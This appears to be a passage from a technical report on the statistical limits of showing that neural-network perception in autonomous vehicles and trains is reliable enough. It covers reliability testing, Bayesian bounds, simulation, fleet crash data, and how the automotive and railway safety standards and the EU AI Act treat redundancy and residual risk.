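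Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence in fairly unreliable systems, as Knight and Leveson's did, but cannot confirm it in extremely reliable ones. A more elaborate model of joint failures has the same problem, because someone would have to check its accuracy at failure rates too low to measure.

They allow one exception, for a system that receives only one input a day. If a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.3 years. Engineers can also replay recorded drives faster than real time, but a perception system processes many frames a second, and someone still has to record and label those frames.

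Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through degrees of belief. They considered an observer who knows nothing about a program beforehand and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one tenth. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the system must first run for a billion hours without one.

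Correcting each failure during testing helps less and less. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, after the 40th failure the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after the 130th it was 70 times. The common faults appear early, so those that remain are rare and take longer to find. A correction can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular concern with neural networks, because retraining a network on a missed pedestrian can change many of its weights and affect how it reads images it previously read correctly.

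### Evidence from outside the test

Engineers can have evidence of a system's reliability besides its test results. They may have built similar systems before, used a careful development process or proved that parts of the software are correct. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such evidence helps, but they doubt that it can close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

If a development method has met its target in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has about an 8% chance of falling short. The formula assumes that the new system resembles the old ones and that all ten really met the target, which is hard to know if the target is extremely strict. Low dependence between versions in earlier projects is weak evidence for the same reason.

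A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. This seriously limits proofs about perception, because nobody has a complete formal description of what a pedestrian looks like. Proofs may be more useful for the voter and the fallback, which are simpler.

#### A cautious use of prior belief

Conservative Bayesian inference combines earlier evidence with test results while assuming as little as possible. Suppose that an engineer needs an error rate below r and has good reason to believe, with probability θ, that it is no higher than ε, which is lower than r. The most cautious version of this belief puts the rate at exactly ε if the engineer is right and only just above r if not. After N tests without an error, the probability that the rate is acceptable is then at least

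θe^(−εN) / [θe^(−εN) + (1 − θ)e^(−rN)].

If the engineer is 90% sure that the rate is at most a tenth of the limit, reaching 95% confidence takes 0.83/r tests instead of 3/r. In the German example, that is still more than 400 billion frames. If the engineer is only 50% sure, it takes 3.3/r tests, slightly more than under the ordinary rule. The method makes good use of earlier evidence, but a small test can add only a little confidence, so most of it must come from the initial belief, which needs its own evidence.

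### Simulation and unlabelled data

Simulation can test dangerous situations directly, without the long stretches of ordinary driving between them. Suppose that a child runs into the road once in 100,000 kilometres and the system is allowed to miss at most one such child in a billion kilometres. It must then miss no more than one child in 10,000. By the 3/N rule, 30,000 simulated encounters without a miss would support this, whereas ordinary driving would require 3 billion kilometres without a miss.

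This saving depends on knowing how often each situation occurs and on simulated children being as hard to detect as real ones. It also covers only the situations someone thought to simulate. Gottschalk and colleagues kept apparently harmless frames in their calculation because fatal crashes with automated driving systems have begun in situations people would not consider dangerous.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, tested an automated golf cart in a virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory. The laboratory tests revealed three problems that had not appeared in the virtual tests. A panel with a picture of a car represented the vehicle ahead, and the network often classified the whole panel as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. The lidar failed to detect an obstacle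 in the camera's blind spot. After a single false braking signal, the cart could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.

The virtual environment could not simulate the full lidar in real time, so the researchers used only the data from directly ahead. The timing also varied from run to run, so they could not repeat a test exactly after changing the software. They still found simulation valuable, but estimating a real vehicle's failure rate reliably from such results would require further evidence.

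Using unlabelled data can also reduce the cost. Gottschalk and colleagues suggest using a strong network to produce provisional labels and comparing the vehicle's network with it. People would label only a moderate sample, to check how closely disagreements between the networks match real errors. Companies could collect disagreements from a whole fleet in the same way. But the method is least informative about shared errors, which often produce no disagreement.

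### What driving data can show

Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that a few million miles could be enough to compare the crash and injury rates of self-driving cars with those of human drivers, because crashes and injuries are much more common than deaths. Fleets have since driven far enough to make such comparisons. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and their colleagues at Waymo found significantly fewer injury crashes than their benchmarks for human drivers predicted.

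This is stronger evidence than a simulation or a small test set, but it does not establish the fatality rate. At the US average that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles of human driving would lead to about 0.6 deaths, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have a good chance of recording none. Larger fleets can reach 275 million miles, which makes a direct comparison with human drivers more realistic than it was in 2016. Showing that a fleet is ten times as safe would still take 2.75 billion miles without a death.

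Fleet data become available only after the cars are on public roads. They apply to the places and weather in which the cars drove, and to the software the cars ran at the time. If an update replaces the perception networks, the company has to argue that the old results still apply. Crash data also measure the performance of the whole vehicle. A low crash rate may come from careful driving or other road users' reactions, so it doesn't show how often two perception channels miss the same object.

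### What standards and law require

Standards and laws require developers to reduce the risk from a perception system to an acceptable level and to justify their claim that they have done so, but they do not require the system to be correct every time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic control systems, highly recommends statistical testing of software at its strictest safety level, but also acknowledges that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

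#### Cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics or software. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Developers can split a D requirement between two redundant elements, for example by developing each to level B. Each element must meet the original requirement on its own, and the two must be sufficiently independent.

To show independence, developers look for causes that could make both elements fail, such as a shared power supply, and then prevent those causes or control their effects. This analysis is mainly qualitative and does not require developers to measure the correlation between the elements' errors. Two identical copies of a program generally do not count as independent, and it would be hard to argue that two networks trained on the same images do. The standard sets numerical targets for random hardware failures, such as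 fewer than one in 100 million hours at level D, but not for errors that a network has learned.

Many perception errors occur when nothing has malfunctioned, as when a working network fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog. ISO 21448 covers these cases. Developers identify situations in which the system could be dangerous, search for unknown ones, and set criteria for how much risk is acceptable, based for example on the accident rate of human drivers. The standard allows a residual risk that meets these criteria rather than requiring perfect correctness. Using different sensors or networks can reduce the risk, but the standard has no general requirement for redundancy or independence. If developers use independence to justify a smaller test, they have to prove that the sensors or networks are independent.

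ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers must present a structured argument, supported by evidence about the data, training and tests, that the remaining risk from the system's errors is acceptable. Redundancy can be part of that argument, but the specification sets no limit on how correlated the networks' errors can be.

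#### Trains

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, sets separate development requirements for four safety integrity levels and a basic level for less critical software. According to *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, the 2023 edition mentions the challenges of machine learning but contains no detailed safety requirements for it. The standard therefore has no specific test for whether the three networks in a track-detection system are independent enough, and no accepted error rate for them. The developers have to agree on a safety argument with the assessor.

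#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The article names technical redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. It does not require redundant parts to be independent or explain how to show that they are. Under Article 9, providers must also reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable.

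Article 15 applies only indirectly to cars and trains covered by the EU's vehicle and railway laws. The European Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it adopts new rules under those laws. The article applies directly to some other systems, such as AI safety components used to manage road traffic.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including road traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws.
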